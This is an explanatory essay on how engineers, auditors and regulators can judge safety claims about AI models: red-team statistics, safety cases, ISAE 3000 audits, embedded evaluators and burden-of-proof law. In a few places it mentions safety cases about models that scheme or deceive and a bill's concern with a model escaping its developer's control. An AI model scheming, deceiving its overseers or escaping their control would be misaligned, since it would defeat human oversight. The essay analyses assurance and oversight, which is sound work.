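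Shared causes of failure are more dangerous when a developer relies on backup safeguards. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one in 174 harmful prompts, and a separate classifier misses one in 100 harmful answers. If their failures are independent, a harmful answer gets through about once in 17,400 prompts. But if the unusual wording that gets past the model also gets half of those answers past the classifier, the rate is one in 348, which is 50 times higher than the estimate that assumes independence.

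Littlewood and Strigini report that when several teams separately write programs to do the same job, those programs are less likely to fail together than identical copies, but much more likely to do so than if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard, and different teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones. An AI system's safeguards can have the same problem, so before multiplying their failure rates, the developer should attack them all together and measure how often the whole system fails.

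### How confident can a developer be?

Barrett and colleagues used a method called Assurance 2.0 to try to assign a probability to their seven-day claim. Reviewers first check the logic of a case, then look for reasons to doubt the case, and finally decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. They can also assign a probability to each basic claim and combine the results.

Multiplying illustrative probabilities for the seven parts of the argument, including 60 percent for timely detection, gave 20 percent confidence in the seven-day claim. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each part, gave zero. Confidence in each part would have to be about 99.3 percent for either method to give 95 percent overall. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could justify such high figures, and a complete safety case would have many more parts.

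The cautious method is more useful than they suggest. Adding the doubts gives an exact answer only when no two doubts can come true together, not when the doubts are independent, as they say. In every other case it gives a minimum level of confidence, even if the doubts are related, so a reviewer can use it without knowing how the premises depend on one another.

Many safety engineers distrust numerical measures of confidence. Of 19 practitioners interviewed in one study, 13 had a negative view of these methods and only one had a positive view. Two NASA researchers found that some of the methods can produce implausible results. A more thorough safety case may also score worse, because each extra claim adds some doubt. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, recommend using its confidence totals to compare arguments and find weak points, while giving little importance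 to the exact values.

Barrett and colleagues suggest having several language models take the role of the experts who estimate the basic probabilities. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect, but not necessarily accurate, since models with similar training may share the same mistakes. Their recommendation that outsiders try to find flaws in the safety case is easier to defend.

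Developers face a harder problem when they rely on monitoring to catch unforeseen dangers. If they doubt that the monitoring is fast enough, they must estimate the remaining risk, which is difficult for an attack that nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, which means limiting the damage and recovering quickly.

Work published in 2026 has mostly tried to adapt safety cases to AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional safety cases assume a stable system built to a specification. Developers often discover what an AI model can do only after training it, and a company that builds on another firm's model may receive updates it did not choose. The paper proposes reusable templates and continual updating. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) uses methods from established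 safety industries to rework earlier safety case sketches about deceptive models and weapons. Templates make cases easier to compare, but a developer can fill one in correctly and still have poor evidence.

Google DeepMind published one of the few detailed safety cases from a developer, arguing that its models could not scheme effectively because they were not good enough at stealth or at understanding their own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that DeepMind had acknowledged important defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) without resolving them, while maintaining that the case would hold in the near future. DeepMind also did not analyze how much confidence each claim needed. The worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* builds on DeepMind's case but relies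 mainly on controls. It lists among its own defeaters that it neither derives its overall limit of 1 in 10,000 nor assesses confidence in meeting it.

Anthropic's 2026 risk reports base their arguments on the company's beliefs about its models' goals and on its monitoring and safeguards. An engineer could not tell whether a rating such as "low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The February report also missed that the classifiers did not run on contractors' platforms, which was a defeater for its argument. A developer therefore needs to check that its safeguards are working everywhere it claims they are.

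### When the author wants approval

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. They are likely to look for evidence that supports their conclusion and to treat objections as obstacles. A long, technical document can then make a weak argument harder to challenge.

In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet that was supposed to identify such dangers.

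Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", but had led its customer to believe the work was complete. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for decades. The people preparing the case therefore treated it as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

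Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod safety case was done badly. Haddon-Cave partly agreed, concluding that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He recommended keeping the method but making the documents shorter, easier to understand and renaming them "risk cases". Developers also know their systems better than anyone else, so an outsider who wrote the case would still depend on them for much of the evidence.

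Another reply is to give someone the job of proving the developer wrong. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, because looking for proof of safety encourages them to overlook problems. Barrett and colleagues also recommend critics from inside and outside the company. This works only if the critics have time, access and the power to delay approval. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved the work without checking it properly.

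The criticism does not show that AI developers should abandon safety cases. Without a safety case, a developer would still favour its own product, and its assumptions would be harder to find. But a safety case should carry little weight until someone who does not benefit from approval has seriously tried to defeat it.

### An engineer's verdict on the 520 prompts

An engineer could treat the model's refusals as a safety function that acts whenever someone makes a harmful request. The clean result supports a failure rate below one in 174 on similar prompts, which is within the numerical range for SIL 2. That alone does not qualify the model for SIL 2, because the standard also sets requirements for how developers design and build a system. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000, the threshold for SIL 4, would take about 30,000 independent prompts with no failures.

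With 1,000 similar requests a day, a rate of one in 174 would mean almost six harmful answers daily, which might be tolerable if they were insults but not if they were usable weapon designs.

The British duty would also require the developer to take any cheap precautions it had skipped, such as having people read all 520 answers and running the prompts on a positive control. Their cost would be trivial compared with the risk, so the developer would have little excuse for releasing the model before taking them.

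The engineer should therefore refuse to sign the statement that the model is "safe to release". If other evidence addressed the catastrophic harms, the engineer could approve a trial with a limited number of users. The trial would include a separate classifier, which testers had already attacked together with the model, and a rehearsed procedure for withdrawing the model. The approval should specify the model version, the permitted uses and the number of harmful answers that would end the trial.

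## What auditors can vouch for, and with how much confidence

An engineer advises the company that will release a model, while an auditor checks the company's statements for outsiders who can't examine the evidence themselves. Accountants have long done this for financial statements, and they now do it for other claims, such as a factory's reported carbon emissions. The main international standard for these other claims is ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Nothing in it prevents an auditor from applying it to a safety claim about an AI model.

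### How an assurance engagement works

Before accepting the job, the auditor must be independent of the company and confirm that suitable criteria exist for judging the company's statement. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the people relying on the report must be able to see them. For the 520 prompts, the criteria would include the list of prompts, the model version, the number of responses to each prompt and a rule for deciding which answers count as harmful.

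"Safe to release" has no agreed criteria, so an auditor should decline to give an opinion on it. The developer could propose some, such as a maximum rate of harmful output. But the auditor would have to reject criteria that left out something readers care about, for example a limit that covered insults but not weapons.

The auditor then decides which errors would be material, meaning that they could reasonably change a reader's decision. Suppose the auditor finds one harmful answer that the developer's scoring program missed. If the developer claimed that the model gave no harmful output, the claim is false. If it claimed instead, with 95 percent confidence, that the harm rate on similar prompts was below 1 percent, the missed answer is not material, because it raises the upper bound only to 0.91 percent. A second missed answer would raise the bound to about 1.2 percent and would be material.

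The auditor then works out where the statement is most likely to be wrong and checks those places most closely, by inspecting records, repeating calculations and interviewing staff. For the 520 prompts, the auditor could confirm the model version from a digital fingerprint of its files, read the transcripts and search the company's computing records for other test runs.

Repeating the test is of limited use because a model's answers vary. If the true harm rate is one in 1,000, a second run has about a 41 percent chance of producing a harmful output even if the first produced none. The criteria should therefore say that the claim covers only one run, on a stated date.

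Auditors usually check a sample of records, and 59 is a common sample size. If 5 percent of the records were wrong, a random sample of 59 would have slightly less than a 5 percent chance of containing no errors. A sample of that size is enough to check whether staff follow a routine procedure, where a few lapses are tolerable, but it is far too small to support a claim of zero errors. An auditor who read 59 of the 520 answers and found nothing harmful could not rule out with 95 percent confidence that 24 of the others were harmful, so for this claim the auditor should read all 520.

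Finally, the auditor writes a conclusion, which is qualified if the statement holds up except for one identified problem, or adverse if what is wrong affects the whole statement. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence, perhaps because the developer has lost the transcripts, gives no conclusion and explains why.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, often relying on interviews and checks that the figures are consistent, and reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material error.

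The value of a limited-assurance conclusion, like that of a failed red-team attack, depends on how hard someone looked. ISAE 3000 therefore requires the report to summarise the work. An auditor who finds signs of a material error must also investigate until they have confirmed it or ruled it out. Even so, limited assurance can range from just enough work to raise a reader's confidence by more than a trivial amount to just short of reasonable assurance.

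Auditors do not express either level as a probability, although they use probabilities to plan their work. In the textbook model, the risk of approving a false statement is the product of three probabilities: that an error arises, that the company's own checks miss it, and that the auditor's tests miss it too. If the first two are 50 percent and 20 percent, and the auditor wants an overall risk of 5 percent, the auditor's tests can miss half of the errors that get past the company's checks.

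A percentage for the auditors' confidence would suggest a precision they don't have. Nobody can measure how often a particular company's errors arise or slip past its checks, and an interview with an engineer has no margin of error. Auditors also seldom learn how many of their favourable opinions were wrong.

An auditor can still vouch for a percentage that someone else calculated. In a reasonable-assurance opinion, the auditor could confirm that the developer calculated the 0.57 percent bound correctly from complete records. The bound's 95 percent confidence level describes the statistical method and is separate from the auditor's confidence in the records, which is a judgement without a number.

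### Assurance levels designed for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much auditors have to rely on the company's word. Several of its authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would have a larger role if companies adopted the proposal.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Feasibility |
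|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | Assess risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted about the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
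| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

Anthropic's classifiers, for example, failed to run on its contractors' platforms. An AAL-1 auditor who relied on the February risk report would probably have missed the problem, because the report did not account for those platforms. An AAL-2 auditor could have found it by listing every platform where people used the models and asking for the classifiers' logs from each. But if a company falsified its logs, an auditor at either level might not notice.

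Deeper access also takes a lot of work. METR's recent study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, including about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a person-year on one question. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Audits that broad would take much longer.

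They also warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. An annual audit can still cover matters that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, but a new model or a serious incident should prompt another review.

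### The annual audit in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement to companies that train very large models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. From 2028, each must hire an auditor to report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on safety frameworks, its written procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor must also describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls.

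The audit clause requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, those standards are normally the accounting profession's rules for auditing financial statements. They cover how to plan an audit and choose a sample, but not how many attempts to break a safeguard are enough. Best practices are scarce too. OpenAI said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards yet existed for evaluators who work inside AI companies.

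The clause does not define substantial compliance or name a level of assurance. It seems to call for a positive opinion, since the lead auditor must certify the results. American accounting standards also support that reading, because they do not let accountants give limited assurance on a company's compliance with a law. But the clause requires competence in AI safety, not an accounting licence, so a firm outside the profession might offer weaker assurance. A report could also list material deviations and still conclude that the developer substantially complied, so the list would be more informative than the conclusion.

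Developers must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents they publish. But they may restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read material on the developer's premises. These restrictions protect secrets but could conflict with ordinary audit practice. ISAE 3000 requires records detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand the work, and an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to produce them.

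Payment is another weak point. The clause forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payment that depends on the results. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year.

How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can greatly affect whether their reports are accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In a field experiment there, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly placed some factories under a new system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and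 the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, but random assignment would be hard while so few evaluators have the necessary skills. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial relationships, standardising contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditing a company and working for it. They also want an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the one that inspects auditors of American public companies. The most useful reform to copy from Gujarat would probably be having a second team repeat some of the work, since auditors who know they may be checked have a reason to be careful whoever pays them.

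### Following a framework and being safe

The Illinois Act requires developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to apply safeguards when models reach them, but lets developers choose the thresholds. A developer could therefore comply fully and release a dangerous model because its thresholds were lenient, or break its own strict rules and release a safe model.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor asked only about the level of risk could have endorsed Anthropic's conclusion. To judge compliance, the auditor would have needed to determine whether the models had crossed the threshold and, if so, whether Anthropic had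 done what its framework then required.

Compliance is easier to audit well than safety, and auditors can often give reasonable assurance about it. No auditor could gather enough evidence with today's methods to give reasonable assurance that a model could not cause a catastrophe. A compliance audit also makes a company's framework worth criticising, because outsiders then know that the company follows it.

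The public may nevertheless mistake a favourable compliance report for a safety certificate. To discourage this, the auditor should state that the opinion does not cover whether the thresholds are strict enough. Auditors may still have to consider some safety claims, because the section of the Act they examine also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they would only need to judge whether the company made those claims reasonably and in good faith.

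### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Evaluators have usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally, and weaknesses in the company's monitoring and procedures. Two developers have recently let evaluators work inside their companies, on quite different terms.

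Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) reports further terms of the agreement in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research published its own details in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

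| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Offices, laptops and internal tools, roughly matching Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
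| Veto or other limits | No veto | Limits on using what employees say | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Its rule on internal models effectively gives it a veto over what they publish on that subject, although Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused.

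The limits on what Apollo Research can publish could matter most when an employee reveals a problem. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a month, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The rule guards against rumours and misunderstandings, and Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. But the rule also gives OpenAI influence over the kind of evidence that auditors interview people to find.

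METR's first assessment at OpenAI will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will examine how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and relays a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's findings may well be useful, but a firm is poorly placed to vouch for a client that has considered buying it.

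In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised evaluators employee-like access, but critics told NPR that the programme fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to its employees. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

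By these terms, METR's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to AAL-2. The Transluce pilot resembles AAL-1, with unusually good access to a few models.

Money is less of a problem here than in an ordinary audit. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing and office facilities, and METR took none from Anthropic for its study of AI research. But a developer can withhold access, and an evaluator that upsets one may not be given access again. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR acknowledged in it that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced how it designed the exercise. A legal right of access like the one in Illinois would weaken that pressure, provided the developer could not replace an auditor who used it.

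### Evidence that auditors cannot publish

Auditors with deep access tend to find evidence that the public can't see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up their work. METR published its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

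Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment, a much broader right than the one it announced in October, which covered only certain categories. METR's work began in August, so an earlier agreement may have applied. The narrower right might not have made much difference, since information about how a company trains its models can be both central to an assessment and valuable to competitors.

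The redactions soon led to a dispute with Britain's Parliament. A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full report. In a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied under the same title that day. He argued that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material, but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December.

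Byrne was asking for what Vishwarupe and colleagues call controlled disclosure, the middle of their three tiers for research papers. In the public tier, authors release everything needed to repeat a test, and a safety claim can have full support. In the controlled tier, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material, while the public gets a summary, the reasons for any redactions and a statement of what the reviewers saw. A claim in this tier has strong but qualified support. Material that authors can't show even in confidence is in the restricted tier and cannot justify a release.

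METR's assessment roughly fits the controlled tier. Its conclusions deserve more weight than Anthropic's word alone, but less than results that anyone could check.

Developers could misuse the tiers by calling evidence sensitive to avoid embarrassment. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let reviewers challenge the chosen tier, and the confidential panel could rule that material was not sensitive enough to withhold. This works for a conference because it can reject a paper. An auditor has less power over a company that controls the evidence, although METR's right to criticise redactions publicly partly makes up for this.

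Controlled disclosure also requires the public to trust a few reviewers, which is a fair objection to it. This matters especially when the evidence is ambiguous, and METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic could give a second team the same access, without publishing anything, to check whether other experts would interpret the material the same way.

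Some weapons-related tests of a model are too dangerous to share publicly, but governments employ people with the clearance to examine them, so evidence that nobody outside the company can see should be rare. Where it does exist, the restricted tier means it counts for little, even if the results are excellent. That may seem unfair to the developer, but a developer's unsupported word is a poor basis for releasing a model that might help someone build a weapon.

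### An auditor's opinion on the 520 prompts

Suppose the auditor has confirmed the model version and read all the answers. To deal with borderline cases, two people scored each answer separately and a third settled their disagreements. The auditor has also searched the developer's computing records for other tests. The report could then include this conclusion:

> The developer states that this version of the model gave no harmful output, under the attached scoring rule, in the specified run of 520 listed prompts. In our opinion, that statement is correct in all material respects. Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the developer omitted other tests of this version that produced harmful output. We express no opinion on whether the model is safe to release.

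The first sentence gives reasonable assurance, because the auditor could check every answer, but the second gives only limited assurance. A developer could have run other tests on computers the auditor never saw, and a search of its records can't rule that out. The report should distinguish the two levels so that readers don't apply the stronger one to both sentences.

The auditor could extend the opinion to the 0.57 percent bound if a statistician had checked how similar the prompts were and the developer had tested its scoring on a positive control. If the prompts must stay secret, the report should explain why and name any outsiders who have seen them.

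The auditor's opinion would cover only the version of the model that was tested. If the developer retrained the model a week later, the developer could still publish the opinion as a record of the old test, but would need new evidence before making the same claim about the retrained model.

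## What regulators must be shown, and who bears the burden

An auditor can only refuse to sign, but a regulator may be able to forbid a release, so the law has to settle what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. In some industries, a company must prove that a product is safe to get approval to sell it. In others, the company can sell first, and the regulator must prove that the product is dangerous before intervening.

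Suppose the law allows at most one harmful output per 1,000 prompts like those in the test, and requires 95 percent confidence. A model produces no harmful outputs on 520 test prompts. A developer that has to prove the model is under the limit fails, because at that confidence the result shows only that the rate is no higher than about one in 174. An agency that has to prove the model is over the limit also fails, because it would need at least three harmful outputs. The model therefore stays off the market if the developer bears the burden of proof, and goes on sale if the agency does.

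Small tests lead to mistakes whether the agency or the developer has the burden of proof. A model with five times the permitted rate would produce fewer than three harmful outputs in about 52 percent of such tests, so an agency with the burden could not act against it about half the time. A developer with the burden would need to pass a test with no harmful outputs, and the test would have to be so long that most models with half the permitted rate would fail it too. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's statistical test places the burden on the developer by treating a dangerous ability as absent only if the results justify rejecting the assumption that the model is at or above the limit.

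### Approval first: medicines and chemicals

Under a 1938 American law, a new medicine could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety evidence poor and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

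Proof that a drug works must be "substantial evidence", which the statute defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The results must allow such experts to conclude fairly and responsibly that the drug has its claimed effect. A well-controlled trial compares the drug with something else, such as a placebo, and assigns patients in a way that limits bias. The FDA traditionally expected two trials. If each has a 2.5 percent chance of favouring a useless drug by luck, the chance that both do is one in 1,600. Since 1997 the law has also allowed one trial with confirmatory evidence, and in early 2026 the FDA's leaders said that combination would become the default.

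The same statute has a separate test for safety, which is the better model for AI. The FDA must refuse a drug if the company has not carried out "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether it is safe, if the results do not show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. The company therefore loses if doubt remains. But the FDA weighs risks against benefits, so it will approve a cancer drug with side effects that it would not accept in a headache pill.

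Drug trials, like a test of 520 prompts, cannot rule out rare harms. International guidelines suggest that about 1,500 people should take a medicine before approval if it is intended for long-term treatment of a condition that isn't life-threatening. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of them suffered could still affect one patient in 500. Regulators accept this risk and keep monitoring medicines after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

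The EU's chemicals law, REACH, assigns the burden of proof according to the hazard. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, and the data requirements grow at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The European Chemicals Agency checks that every file is complete but examines only some of them closely, so registration does not amount to approval. For the most worrying substances, a company must obtain permission for each use by showing either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. To restrict any other substance, authorities must show that the risk is unacceptable.

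### Sale first: benzene and asbestos

In the late 1970s the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, cut the limit for benzene in factory air from 10 parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA assumed that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Under the leading opinion, OSHA had to show, with substantial evidence, that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. A one in 1,000 chance of death could be significant, but one in a billion clearly was not. OSHA did not have to wait for deaths, and could use cautious assumptions. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that this made workers carry the burden of medical uncertainty. OSHA adopted the same limit again in 1987, with estimates of the risk.

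Proving danger can be the smaller part of an agency's burden. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, but in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. Nobody seriously disputed that asbestos causes cancer. The agency lost mainly because the statute also required it to choose the least burdensome adequate measure, and it had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. Congress rewrote the statute in 2016, and new chemicals now need a finding from the EPA before they go on sale.

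"Substantial evidence" means something different in these two cases than in drug law. The FDA uses the term for the trials that a company must carry out. A court reviewing an agency uses it to mean only enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the agency's finding. Both meanings can apply in one dispute. If the FDA refuses a drug for lack of substantial evidence from trials and the company sues, the judge asks whether the FDA had reasonable grounds for refusing. An AI law that required "substantial evidence of safety" without defining it could be read as requiring controlled trials or little more than a plausible file.

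Where a statute doesn't call for substantial evidence, courts usually ask whether the agency's decision was arbitrary. The agency must have considered the relevant data and given reasons that connect the data to its choice. The same test applies when an agency relaxes a rule. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against an agency that had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not explained why it didn't require airbags instead.

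Applicants can also complain that an agency never told them what proof it wanted. Makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids argued this after the FDA rejected their applications, and an appeals court agreed. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FDA on that point, finding its decisions consistent enough with its earlier guidance. An AI regulator that had published no guidance would find it harder to defend itself.

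### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not require approval before release. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can contest this presumption, but bears the burden of supplying "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception.

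Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that gives them one way to show they comply. Companies that sign it define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and decide in advance which tiers are acceptable. They must add a safety margin that allows for weak tests and for safeguards that might fail. They may release the model only if they judge each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

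The code sets no maximum probability of harm. A company chooses its own limit, then sends the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the release and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Companies that don't sign the code must show by other adequate means that they comply with the Act.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market in August 2025 comply. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can require more safeguards if its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and where necessary it can restrict or recall a model.

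The developer must produce a reasoned case but doesn't have to persuade anyone before release. If the Commission wants to intervene afterwards, it must find the fault. This works when harm is reversible, but not when a developer publishes model weights, which nobody can recall.

### American policy and the bills of late 2026

President Trump opened his 2026 executive order on frontier AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order set up a voluntary 30-day review before release and prohibited mandatory licensing, according to *New AI Executive Order*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. The government uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models are covered.

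The administration finished a framework for these reviews in August and, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), did not plan to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also calls it de facto licensing. If they are right, developers must get approval first, without a stated standard of proof. Outsiders can't tell what a developer must show, and a developer that disagreed with the government would have no published criteria to cite in court.

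The administration has also restricted models as dangerous. It suddenly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of threat reports from private companies. CyberScoop found that those reports described abilities already available in older, open-source and Chinese models, and that it was unclear why the government had restricted these two. Evidence that applies equally to unrestricted models is a weak reason to restrict them.

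Three bills would replace this arrangement. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, comes closest to drug law. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would test it.

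The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said developers should "be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months.

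Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The July 2026 version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported that version, explained that licensed verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework, if followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the department's emergency orders could reach models in internal use. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that developers would have to report four kinds of incident, three of which involved no actual harm. Regulators would therefore learn of many problems they had no power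 to act on. The revised bill, unlike the July version, would leave stronger state laws in place.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge for the order. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, observes that much would depend on the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent".

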